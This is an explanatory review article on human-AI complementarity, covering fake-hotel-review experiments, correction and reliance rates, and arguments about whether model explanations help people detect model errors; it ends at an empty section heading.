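# Human-AI complementarity and whether explanations help people detect model errors

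## What it means for a person and an AI to do better together

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person working with an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes more accurate decisions than either makes alone. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and machine learning study it because in many organisations an AI system gives an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist might see a suggested diagnosis next to a scan, or a moderator at a travel website might see a warning that a hotel review may be fake. Often the system also shows support for its answer, such as a few highlighted words or a paragraph of reasoning.

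The person then has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Someone who accepts every answer will be exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, the person has to reject the AI's answer when it is wrong and mostly accept it when it is right. Experiments since 2019 have tested whether people can do this, and whether explanations help.

### Complementary performance and augmentation

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this synergy in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments. Augmentation is a lower bar, which requires only that the person does better with the AI's help than without it, even if the AI alone would do better still.

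Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found augmentation on one task and complementary performance on another. They asked online workers to sort 30 hotel reviews into genuine and fake, and asked other workers to name the birds in 30 photographs. Some participants worked alone. Others saw answers from a simulated AI that was right on 22 of the 30 cases (73%), along with notes on the kinds of case where it did badly. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with this help, which is augmentation, but copying the AI's answers would have scored 73%. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which is complementary performance. The groups were small, at about 25 people each, and the improvement on birds was barely statistically significant.

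Experimenters who don't measure how the AI performs alone can't tell whether a person and an AI together do better than both or only better than the person, and most don't measure it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from experiments with generative AI, of which only 171 included the AI's performance alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but in those 171 cases they did worse than the better of the person and the AI.

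Augmentation can still be the right thing to measure when the law or professional ethics requires a human decision, because the AI can't decide alone and the useful comparison is with the unaided person. Elsewhere, people who praise human-AI teams usually assume that the team beats both the person and the AI, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two.

Complementary performance also leaves a good deal out, as Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They define it as a team error lower than either member's error alone. A team that gets 41% of cases right would therefore pass if each member alone got 40%. The definition ignores the extra time and effort the gain may require. Applying it also requires the correct answers, so it can be used to describe a radiologist's record on last year's scans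 but not to guide a decision about the current one.

### Emulation tasks and discovery tasks

How well a person can check an AI's answer depends on what the person already knows about the task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) introduced a distinction between two uses of machine learning, and the computer scientist Chenhao Tan and several colleagues have based much of their work on it.

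In an emulation task, such as deciding whether a document is about sport, people already know how to give the right answers, and developers build the model to copy them. Human readers set the standard, so a model that disagreed with all of them would be wrong.

In a discovery task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, people cannot reliably give the right answers, and the right answers do not depend on their judgement. A review is fake if its writer never stayed at the hotel, however convincing it sounds. A model trained on enough known cases may pick up patterns that people have never noticed or that seem odd to them. Some of these patterns may be genuine and others accidents of the training data, and a person who does not know the subject has trouble telling them apart.

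Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed over 100 papers in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* and classified tasks by where the correct answers come from. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is a discovery task because the answer depends on what the defendant later does, not on what judges think. Most of the experiments in the survey used discovery tasks, since people need little help with emulation tasks, where the correct answers come from human judgment. Lai and colleagues also warn that a gain on an emulation task may only mean that paid online workers made fewer careless mistakes.

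In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) define an emulation task as one where the person has perfect knowledge of how to answer. The two tests usually give the same result. They can differ when a person could work out the answer with enough time but has not done so, as in many practical tasks.

Both the 2020 paper and Chen and colleagues describe emulation and discovery as two ends of a spectrum. A model that only copies experts can still teach a novice something new. But whether a task is emulation or discovery doesn't depend on the person's expertise. A doctor who judges whether a heart rate is abnormal applies an existing standard, so the task is emulation. Choosing the best treatment for a patient with cancer is discovery even for a specialist, because the outcome depends on biological processes that no doctor fully understands.

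### Learning the rule and spotting the errors

Three terms help describe what a person might gain from an AI. The task rule maps each case to its correct answer, and the model rule maps each case to the model's answer. A model error is a case where the two answers differ. Chen and colleagues call the two rules decision boundaries and build a formal argument on these ideas.

One possible gain is that the person learns the task rule. Experimenters can test for this by taking the AI away and giving the person new cases. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tool and Trainer?* with 576 medical novices who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Novices who had an AI's help during training were later more accurate, both with the AI and without it. The researchers point out that a novice can diagnose better with a tool without learning anything, simply by copying its answer.

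*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn from an AI's help. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat, came up in three questions, first without help, then with help, then without it again. When the simulated AI gave a recommendation and an explanation, people chose better with its help but showed no learning on the later question. When it gave only the explanation, so that people had to reach the answer themselves, they chose better and also learned.

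The other possible gain is the ability to spot model errors. Testing for it requires looking separately at the cases where the AI is wrong. The nutrition experiments could not do this because their simulated AI was always right, though a participant who had learned about avocados might well have caught a wrong answer about guacamole.

The fake-review experiment included such cases. Cabrera and colleagues placed most of the AI's errors in two groups: very short reviews, where it was right 40% of the time, and reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where it was right 20% of the time. Some participants saw a note giving the AI's accuracy for that kind of review each time one came up. They did no better on these two groups than participants who had no AI. Their overall gain came from the remaining reviews, where they followed the AI more often. Since a review is either genuine or fake,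 reversing the AI's answer on every review with more than three exclamation marks would have been right 80% of the time. The researchers suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

Someone who knows the task rule completely can spot every model error. Partial knowledge helps much less, especially if it came from the model. A person who learns from a model's answers also learns its mistakes, and will then agree with the model where a second opinion is needed. There is a hint of this in the cancer study by He and colleagues, where novices who had AI help in training made more mistakes in common with one another than novices who had it only while diagnosing.

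### Kinds of explanation

An explanation, in this literature, is anything that a system shows to account for its answer. The main kinds are:

- Highlights, which mark the words or the parts of an image that weighed most in the answer.
- Similar examples, which let the person compare the case with others whose answers are known.
- Counterfactuals, which show how the case would have to differ for the model to give another answer.
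- Written reasoning, which sets out in ordinary language why the answer is supposed to be right.
- Cited evidence, which points to the passages or documents that are supposed to support the answer.

Many systems also show a probability that the answer is right. A person can use it to decide how cautious to be, but it does not explain why the system gave that answer.

These kinds differ in how much work they leave to the reader. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) separates evidence from mechanism, an account of how the evidence leads to the answer. Suppose the question is whether a certain album came out in 1997. The evidence might be two highlighted sentences, one that names the album and one that begins "It was released on July 1, 1997". The reader still has to work out that "it" refers to the album, which is easy for anyone who reads English. In a discovery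 task, the reader may have no way to supply the missing step.

### Overreliance, underreliance and the correction rate

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behavior rather than feelings. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that trust guides the intention to rely on a system, but people also rely on it to save time or reduce their workload. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measurement methods, uses a definition of good reliance that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

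The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person's final answer is right. If there are only two possible answers, a person who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one, but if there are more, the person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong answer.

In an invented example, an AI and a person each judge the same 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The AI gets 80 right. The person alone gets 70 right, including 8 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. Later the person judges the cases again with the AI's answers on the screen.

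| | Right where the AI is right (80 cases) | Right where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Person alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Perfect chooser between the two answers | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Person who sees the AI's answer | 74 | 4 | 78 |

A perfect chooser, who always picked the right answer when either the person or the AI had it, would score 88. The chooser would miss the other 12 cases because both are wrong. The room for complementary performance is the gap between 80 and 88, and in practice this room can be narrow. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of their test items.

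Seeing the AI's answer raises the person's score from 70 to 78, which is augmentation. The person gets 12 cases right that they would have got wrong alone, but also gives up 4 correct answers, which halves the correction rate from 40% to 20%. Overreliance is now 16 cases in 20, and underreliance is 6 in 80. The team scores two points below the AI alone.

A short formula shows what the team would need. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the correction rate and *u* the share of the AI's right answers that the person rejects. Then:

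team accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

The team's accuracy is greater than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pu*. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the correction rate has to be more than four times the rate of underreliance. With underreliance at 7.5%, the person has to correct more than 30% of the AI's errors. If the person had still corrected the original 40%, the team would have scored 82% and beaten both the person and the AI working alone. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the correction rate has to be more than 19 times the rate of underreliance, so a better AI leaves less room for mistaken overrides.

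Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a matching condition for the case where the AI is more accurate than the person. When the final decision always follows any answer the two agree on, the team beats the AI only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the invented example, 4 overrides are right and 6 are wrong, so the condition is not met.

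The correction rate has also dropped in real experiments. In the bird task, the AI was right on only one in five photographs of two similar woodpeckers. Participants who saw its answers without notes did worse on those photographs than participants who had no AI.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report the two rates separately for a set of hard visual puzzles. People had to find the missing panel of a pattern, and the researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People alone solved 24.6%. The groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without further support, solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, but they corrected only 16% to 38% of the AI's errors. In the best group, which also saw the AI's probabilities, people accepted 75.8% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones. Under the formula,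 those rates give an accuracy of 60.5%, half a percentage point above what people would have scored by copying the AI every time.

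## Spotting fake hotel reviews with a model's help

Some of the first experiments on explanations in a discovery task used a set of 1,600 hotel reviews. Half are genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, wrote the other half by imagining a stay at one of the hotels. A person or a model has to judge from the text alone whether a review is genuine.

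People are very bad at spotting fake hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), participants who worked alone got 51.1% right, when guessing would have scored about 50%. Lai and Tan also trained a linear classifier on 80% of the reviews, and this simple model got 87% of the remaining 320 right. It gives every word a weight towards "genuine" or "fake" and classifies a review by the total weight of its words.

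That figure applies to this set of reviews and is weak evidence about fakes in general. For example, no method that uses only the text would catch a fake copied word for word from a genuine review.

### Highlights, answers and stated accuracy

Lai and Tan compared nine groups of 80 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker judged 20 of the 320 reviews, after three practice reviews with the correct answers. Workers earned five cents per review, plus two cents for each one they got right.

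One group saw only the reviews. Three groups each saw a different explanation without the model's answer: the ten words with the largest weights, shown in a single colour; the same words, shaded darker or lighter according to their weight; or the most similar genuine and fake reviews from the training data. The other groups saw the model's answer, alone or with additional information.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
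|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The model's answer and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

When participants saw explanations without the model's answer, the two kinds of highlighting gave a small but statistically significant improvement, and the similar reviews did not give a significant one. The improvement from highlighting may have come from the practice reviews. One of them was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant described looking for "my" and "I" in later reviews.

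When people could see the model's answer, adding an explanation made them follow it more often, even if the explanation was meaningless. People who saw the answer with ten randomly chosen words highlighted agreed with the model on 73.4% of reviews, significantly more than people who saw the answer alone. With the real highlights, agreement was 78.7%.

Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told other groups, falsely, that the model was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. A model that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than guessing, yet people who read the 50% figure followed the model more than people who read no figure. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" reduced agreement with it by about 10 percentage points, to roughly the level among people who read no figure.

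### Why the team lost to the model

A person who scores 51% alone will score higher the more often they follow a model that scores 87%. They will beat the model only if most of the answers they reject are wrong.

In all five main groups that saw the model's answers, people accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. The difference was statistically significant in only two, the group that read the 87% figure and the group with random highlights.

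The group with shaded words was 72.5% accurate and agreed with the model 78.7% of the time. Since each review has only two possible answers, it follows that the group accepted about 79% of the model's right answers and about 74% of its wrong ones. In every 100 reviews, they rejected about 18 of the model's 87 right answers and corrected only 3 or 4 of its 13 errors.

Under the formula given earlier, a team can beat a model this accurate only if the correction rate is almost seven times the underreliance rate. Here the correction rate was about 26% and the underreliance rate about 21%. If people had rejected the same number of answers at random, they would still have scored about 71%. So people's choice of when to follow the model added very little to the team's accuracy, which came almost entirely from how often they followed it.

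People also judged their own performance poorly. About 42% estimated their score to within a band of five reviews, while 40% guessed too low and 18% too high. One participant who had managed hotels and read many guests' comment cards hoped to have been "pretty accurate", but got 10 out of 20 right.

### Teaching the rule before the test

One possible reason for these results is that people had no chance to learn what the highlighted words meant. In 2020, Lai and colleagues tried teaching people this first, using two kinds of tutorials that they tested separately and together.

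The first was a list of six guidelines from scientific papers on fake reviews. According to the guidelines, writers of fake reviews tend to mention things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and to use more emotional words and superlatives. Genuine reviewers are more specific about space and location, and use words such as "small" and "bathroom".

The second was a series of ten reviews from the training data. People judged each one, then saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the ten most important words, colored red if they suggested a fake review and green if they suggested a genuine one. Some people saw randomly chosen reviews, and others saw reviews that an algorithm had picked either to cover the most important words or to repeat those words at intervals.

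In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 reviews each without help from the model. Those who had taken a tutorial scored about 60%. People scored higher with each of the five versions of the tutorial than with no tutorial, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for the randomly chosen reviews. People who studied the carefully chosen reviews did no better than those who studied the random ones. Of the people who saw both guidelines and carefully chosen reviews, 90% called the tutorial helpful, although their improvement was not statistically significant.

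So people learned something about the task rule, but much less than the model had. They learned nothing directly about model errors, because the model classified all ten tutorial reviews correctly. This happened by chance, but it was likely, since models usually do better on their training data.

A second experiment gave another 480 people the full tutorial and then different amounts of help during the task. Highlights in one colour made no significant difference to accuracy. Highlights in red and green raised accuracy from about 60% to above 70%, and adding the model's answer, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy brought no significant further gain.

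Lai and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people did about as well with the coloured words alone as with the model's answer, and so made more of the decision themselves. But the colours nearly reveal the model's answer. The classifier works by adding up weights, so a reader who counts the red and green words will often reach the same answer. Lai and Tan used a single colour in the 2019 experiment to avoid this. The gain from coloured highlights therefore does not show that people understood the rule any better.

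Only 2 of 480 people in the first experiment, and 26 of the 320 who had coloured highlights in the second, did better than the model on their own 20 reviews. Some of them may have been lucky, since 20 reviews is a small sample.

A third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that was more accurate on these reviews (90.9% against 86.3%). People did better with highlights from the linear classifier and were more likely to find its tutorial useful. Training improved people's accuracy with both models. A more accurate model can evidently help people less if the words it highlights make less sense to them.

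### Why "Chicago" points to a fake

The word "Chicago" is one of the classifier's strongest signs of a fake review. In one invented review, which begins "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", the classifier also weights "my", "I" and "will" towards fake. All the hotels are in Chicago and a real guest could easily mention the city, so the weight on "Chicago" looks absurd at first.

The likely reason is that someone who has never been to the hotel has few details to write about. A real guest can mention the small bathroom or the street noise, while a person inventing a stay tends to name the city instead.

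Readers who see only a red word have to work this out for themselves, and most don't. Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud as they took a tutorial and judged reviews. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about why certain words suggested a review was genuine or fake, and made up reasons to help them remember. Seven of them mostly memorised words or matched patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive," but could not "find a rhyme or reason" for it. Another decided that nobody would bother to write a fake review longer than five lines.

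A few students did work out something close to the published guidelines, such as that fake reviews lack specifics. Understanding why a word is suspicious helps people catch the classifier's errors. Suppose a review of a New York hotel compares it with one in Chicago. Here "Chicago" is a specific detail from the writer's travels, so the usual reason for suspecting the word doesn't apply. A reader who knows that reason can see that the classifier may be wrong, while one who has only memorised the word will make the same mistake as the classifier.

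Language models may be able to explain why certain words help predict whether a review is fake. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), researchers gave a language model the most predictive words from the same kind of list and asked what language patterns might explain them. For "hotel", "Chicago" and "millennium", the model proposed that fake reviews often use generic terms and the names of well-known places or brands.

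To check for invented explanations, the researchers had the same language model classify reviews with these patterns in its instructions, reasoning that a real pattern should make it more accurate. This is a reasonable test of whether a pattern exists in the data, but finding out whether people would learn more from "fake reviews name famous places" than from the word "Chicago" in red takes an experiment with people.

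### Cases unlike the training data

The New York example suggests that people might contribute more when the cases change. Experimenters usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test cases are much like the training cases. In practice, cases can drift away from the training data. Models tend to make more errors on these cases, which researchers call out-of-distribution.

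Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people help more on such cases. They used three other datasets instead of hotel reviews. Two contained profiles of criminal defendants, and the task was to predict whether the person would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. The third contained short biographies, and the task was to identify the person's profession from five options.

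The researchers trained each AI on only part of the data, leaving out defendants under 25 or 26 and biographies shorter than 281 characters. In each task, 1,296 participants then each judged ten cases like the training data and ten unlike it. The table gives the accuracy of the AI and of people who had no help.

| Task | AI, familiar cases | People alone, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
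|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending in two years | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

On familiar cases, people with the AI's help did worse than the AI alone in every task and with every kind of explanation. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases. In the defendant task it almost disappeared, and some groups scored slightly above the AI, though never by a statistically significant amount. In the biography task, people still did significantly worse.

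Much of this change came from the AI getting worse. *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024), a dissertation that includes these experiments, reports that on biographies, people who saw the AI's answers with ordinary highlights scored 73.4% on the familiar long texts and 73.5% on the unfamiliar short ones. The AI's own accuracy fell by about seven points between the two.

People's behaviour did change in some ways. They accepted more of the AI's right answers on short biographies, perhaps because longer texts gave them more confidence to overrule it. In the task about release terms, people agreed less often with the AI's wrong answers when the defendants were young. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people can notice obvious mistakes. However, agreement with wrong answers also dropped among people who never saw the AI's answers, so at least part of the drop must have occurred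 because people's own guesses happened to differ more from the AI's errors in these cases.

The researchers also favored the people by choosing the split and the random sample that made the AI's accuracy drop the most, but complementary performance still did not appear. On the young defendants, the AI and the people had almost the same accuracy, so equal accuracy was not enough either. This matters for other experiments that deliberately match human and AI accuracy.

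Fake reviews have changed since 2019 because language models can now write them. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) covers fake product reviews that language models wrote by imitating real ones. When the researchers had language models pick out the fakes, all the models were heavily biased towards calling reviews real. People had a weaker bias in the same direction and did better than the most advanced models in the study.

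The comparison with the Chicago reviews is loose, because these were general-purpose models following an instruction, while Lai and Tan's classifier had learned from hundreds of known fakes. Still, copying the model's answer, which was the best policy for the Chicago reviews, would have been a poor one here. Someone who had memorised the 2019 signs of a fake might do no better, since a language model imitating real reviews can mention a small bathroom as easily as a real guest can.

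### Explanations that people can experiment with

After the tutorials, Lai and colleagues suggested letting people try their own ideas on the model. Liu and colleagues built this into the 2021 experiments. For a defendant, people could use sliders and buttons to change details such as age or number of earlier arrests and see whether the AI's answer changed. For a biography, they could delete any word. Other groups saw ordinary highlights. All groups except the unaided one first practised on five or six cases with explanations.

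People were no more accurate with the interactive version than with ordinary highlights, and it did not reduce overreliance. In the task about release terms, people who had it throughout overrelied on the model more than any other group. Yet in both defendant tasks, people with the interactive version found the help more useful than people with ordinary highlights did. As with the 2020 tutorials, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how it affected their decisions.

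A survey at the end gives some idea of why. Liu and colleagues asked people which details had influenced them most. In the task about release terms, people with the interactive version named age and type of offence more often than people with ordinary highlights. They named earlier convictions less often, although these were among the three details most closely related to the outcome. In the task about reoffending, the interactive group named race and sex more often. The tool let people test any idea, but many seem to have used it to test ideas they already had.

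Other patterns were as puzzling as "Chicago". In a pilot study, one participant could not see why the AI treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release, and thought it should be the opposite. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. A slider can show that changing the offence changes the AI's answer, but the user still has to think of the reason. Participants tended to reject the AI's answer when its explanation went against their intuition. This is risky in a discovery task, where the AI's useful patterns may be the unintuitive ones.

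### Choosing what to teach

Some people in the 2021 experiments practised with explanations and then worked without help, which directly tested whether they had learned. The accuracies in Liu show little sign that they had. On long biographies, people scored 63.6% after practising with ordinary highlights and 65.3% with the interactive version, against 63.5% for people who had neither. On short biographies, both groups that had practised with highlights did slightly worse than the group that had neither.

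The only encouraging result is for young defendants. People who had practised with the interactive version and then worked alone scored 60.1% and 59.7% in the two tasks, compared with 55.9% and 54.5% for untrained people. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, people may have gained more from exploring the AI beforehand than from having its help while they decided.

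Five or six practice cases is very few, so it matters which ones people see. Liu later tried to choose both the examples and the ideas to teach with them, using photographs of birds. The ideas, which Liu calls concepts, were short descriptions of features such as the shape of a beak. A good concept for telling two species apart is one that fits one species and not the other. Liu scored each concept *c* with

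D(*c*) = Σ *s*(*y* | *c*) log *s*(*y* | *c*)

where the sum runs over the species *y*, and *s*(*y* | *c*) is the share of the concept's total similarity to the photographs that belongs to species *y*. The score is lowest when the concept fits every species equally and rises as it fits one species more than the rest. The method then picked photographs that strongly showed the concepts for their own species and only weakly showed the others.

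The learners in this study were simulated by simple classifiers whose only input was how well a photograph matched the chosen concepts. Liu tested the method on 200 pairs of species, with three different amounts of teaching material and two sources of test photographs. The chosen photographs usually taught the learners less than photographs picked at random. With five concepts and ten photographs per species, the chosen photographs taught more than random ones on only about 15% of the pairs from the same genus, which are the hardest to tell apart.

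Liu attributes this to random photographs showing more of the variety within a species, while the method kept choosing the most typical ones. Human learners might respond differently, but the result fits the hotel tutorials, where random reviews taught people at least as well as chosen ones. Typical examples also prepare people poorly for finding model errors, which are likely to be among the less typical cases.

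People can learn from an AI, as the novices in the lung cancer study by He and colleagues did. Their success suggests that the failures with hotel reviews and defendants came more from short lessons and unexplained rules than from a general limit on human learning. But those novices also had more mistakes in common, and a tutorial that shows only the model's successes gives students no way to avoid that.

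## The argument that explanations cannot reveal errors without human knowledge

The students who memorised that "Chicago" points to a fake review had learned something about the classifier, but they could not tell when it was wrong. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that a person who knows nothing about a task can learn from an explanation how the model behaves, but not where it makes mistakes. Their proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that many real explanations do not meet.

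### The parts of the argument

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hotel-review task |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | The task rule | A review is fake if the writer never stayed at the hotel |
| *g* | The model rule | The classifier adds up the weights of the words |
| *z* | The error indicator | 1 if the classifier gets the review wrong, 0 if it gets it right |
| *e*(*g*) | The method that produces explanations from the model | Highlight the ten words with the largest weights |
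| *H* | What the person already believes about the task | Real guests mention small bathrooms |

In symbols, *z*(*x*) = 1 when *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise. These three functions do not depend on anyone understanding them. A person has their own version of each: a guess at the right answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong.

Chen and colleagues call *H* "human intuitions", meaning only beliefs about the task itself, whether true or false. A doctor, for example, knows where the prostate is and that a dark area on a scan may be a tumour. The ability to tell red from green does not count.

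The argument uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever depends on it. At the start, the person's three guesses are connected by lines without arrowheads, because any guess could influence the others. An operation called "show" represents giving the person a piece of information. Once the person is shown the model's answer, their guess at that answer matches it, and nothing else can influence the guess.

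In an emulation task, the person knows the right answer, so they can spot an error without an explanation by comparing the model's answer with their own.

In a discovery task, the person does not know the right answer. They might change the model's answer because they suspect an error, or they might work out the right answer and only then conclude that the model was wrong. The final decision looks the same either way, so researchers who report that an explanation worked by improving people's trust are making an assumption that their data cannot confirm.

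### Two theorems and an alien

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about explanations that come from the model alone:

- Theorem 1: When the model's answer is hidden, the explanation can improve a person's understanding of the model rule.
- Theorem 2: When the model's answer is visible, the explanation cannot improve a person's understanding of the task rule or of model error beyond what the answer itself provides.

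A corollary follows: in discovery tasks, complementary performance is impossible unless people bring some knowledge of their own.

To see why, take one hotel review and one classifier. The method for producing explanations will highlight the same ten words whether the review is genuine or fake, because it works only from the review and the classifier. Once those two are fixed, the highlights carry no further information about the truth. In symbols, with *y* for the right answer, *x* for the case and *E* for the explanation:

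*P*(*y* | *x*, *g*, *E*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, *g*)

The proof assumes that the model's answer is the best it can give, so nothing else inside the model could improve on it. Someone who knows nothing about the task therefore can't do better than copying the model, with or without an explanation. Without this assumption, an explanation might help them, because it might reveal something true that the model learned from real examples but that its answer alone doesn't show.

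The paper illustrates this with an alien who cannot read any human language and has to sort texts by topic. The model labels a text "sport" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string with "sport", as Theorem 1 allows. But it cannot tell whether the string should go with "sport", so it cannot judge whether the model is right.

A developer who can read the texts is much better placed to use explanations. If the highlights show that the model files any text containing "court" under sport, the developer can predict that it will misfile reports of criminal trials, including ones it has not yet seen. Explanations can therefore help debug a model on an emulation task, even though the developer does not need them to spot individual wrong labels.

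### How well people learn the model rule

According to Theorem 1, people can learn the model rule from explanations, but in practice they may not. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 200 people in a position close to the alien's. Participants saw a jagged line on unlabelled axes and guessed whether a simulated AI would classify it as A or B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley. Random ups and downs of about the same size made this stretch hard to find by eye.

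Shading marked the part of the line that had supposedly mattered to the AI. One group saw the shading on the correct part, while for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped that part. Everyone practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the shading in the right place | Correct predictions of the AI's answer | People who could name the peaks or valleys |
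|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The groups at 70% and 55% did significantly worse than the group with perfect shading, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect shading, many people scored close to chance while others did very well. Some people predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked how it worked.

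The AI in this experiment was always right, so there were no errors to catch. But the results suggest that many people would fail at an earlier step, before they could catch an error. Real explanation methods only approximate what a model does, and users cannot check how good the approximation is.

### Explanations that add outside information

Theorem 2 covers explanations that restate the model, such as highlighted words and counterfactuals. It does not apply to explanations that add information from outside the model.

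Correct answers to other cases are one source of the information needed to detect errors. In the fake-review experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, a note told people that the AI had low accuracy on reviews with many exclamation marks. Even the alien could have used this note by counting the marks and reversing the AI's answer. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend adding this kind of information, for instance by telling people how accurate the model is when "Chicago" is an important word.

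Similar examples with their correct answers also bring in outside information, though perhaps not much. If the examples come from the model's training data, the model may already have made good use of them.

A passage from an encyclopedia can contain facts that the model lacks. The reader has to understand the passage and judge whether the source is reliable, but does not have to know the answer beforehand. A passage that the model made up adds no such facts, even if it looks like evidence.

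### Answers that the model could have improved

The assumption that a model's answer is the best it can give often fails for language models that write out their reasoning. Suppose a model is calculating the price of seven tickets at £8 each and writes "7 × 8 = 54". It might well have multiplied correctly if asked for that step alone. A reader who does not know the total can correct the error by checking the multiplication.

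The reader needs to know arithmetic for this, but not ticket prices. Some slips take even less knowledge to spot. If the reasoning ends with 56 and the final answer is 54, the alien could notice that the symbols differ. But reasoning without a visible slip can still lead to a wrong answer, for example if it starts from a false claim that the reader cannot check.

Theorem 2 is also too strong for models that report probabilities. Suppose a model labels two reviews fake, one with a probability of 99% and the other with 51%, and its probabilities are accurate. Anyone can see from these numbers, which come from the model alone, that the second label is more likely to be wrong. But they cannot improve on it, because "fake" is still more likely to be right. The corollary therefore still holds, since the alien knows more about where the errors are but cannot beat the model. A person with some knowledge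 of hotels could beat it by concentrating on the doubtful cases.

### People who miss what is in front of them

The proof also assumes that people make perfect use of the information they have. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how demanding this is. Their ideal decision-maker sees the case and knows how likely each answer is to be correct given everything in it. If *R* is the best average score that such a person can reach, then:

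*R*(case, AI's answer, explanation) = *R*(case, AI's answer)

If an explanation adds nothing because an ideal decision-maker could have worked it out, then the AI's answer also adds nothing, provided the person can see everything the model sees. But real readers of hotel reviews did about as well as chance, so they clearly had a use for a classifier even though an ideal reader would not.

Together, the two papers imply that an explanation drawn from the model is useless to someone who knows nothing about the task and to someone who knows everything about it. Most people are somewhere in between, and an explanation can help them. For example, an official might know that applicants under 18 need a guardian's signature but skim past the date of birth on a form. The AI recommends approval, and its explanation highlights the date of birth. Although the highlight adds no new facts, it leads the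 official to notice that the applicant is 16 and reject the recommendation.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish people who perceive a case imprecisely from people who know the odds but choose carelessly. They argue that an explanation can help the first group if it is easier to use than the raw details of the case.

They also use this framework to dispute Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's claim that an explanation can improve people's decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. A warning that the model is often unreliable doesn't let people verify an answer, but it may lead them to rely more on what they know.

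Higher accuracy does not prove that people noticed more errors. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the hotel-review experiment and found that adding even randomly placed highlights to the AI's answer raised people's accuracy by about seven percentage points, probably because they followed the model more often.

### Judging what the model used and how it used it

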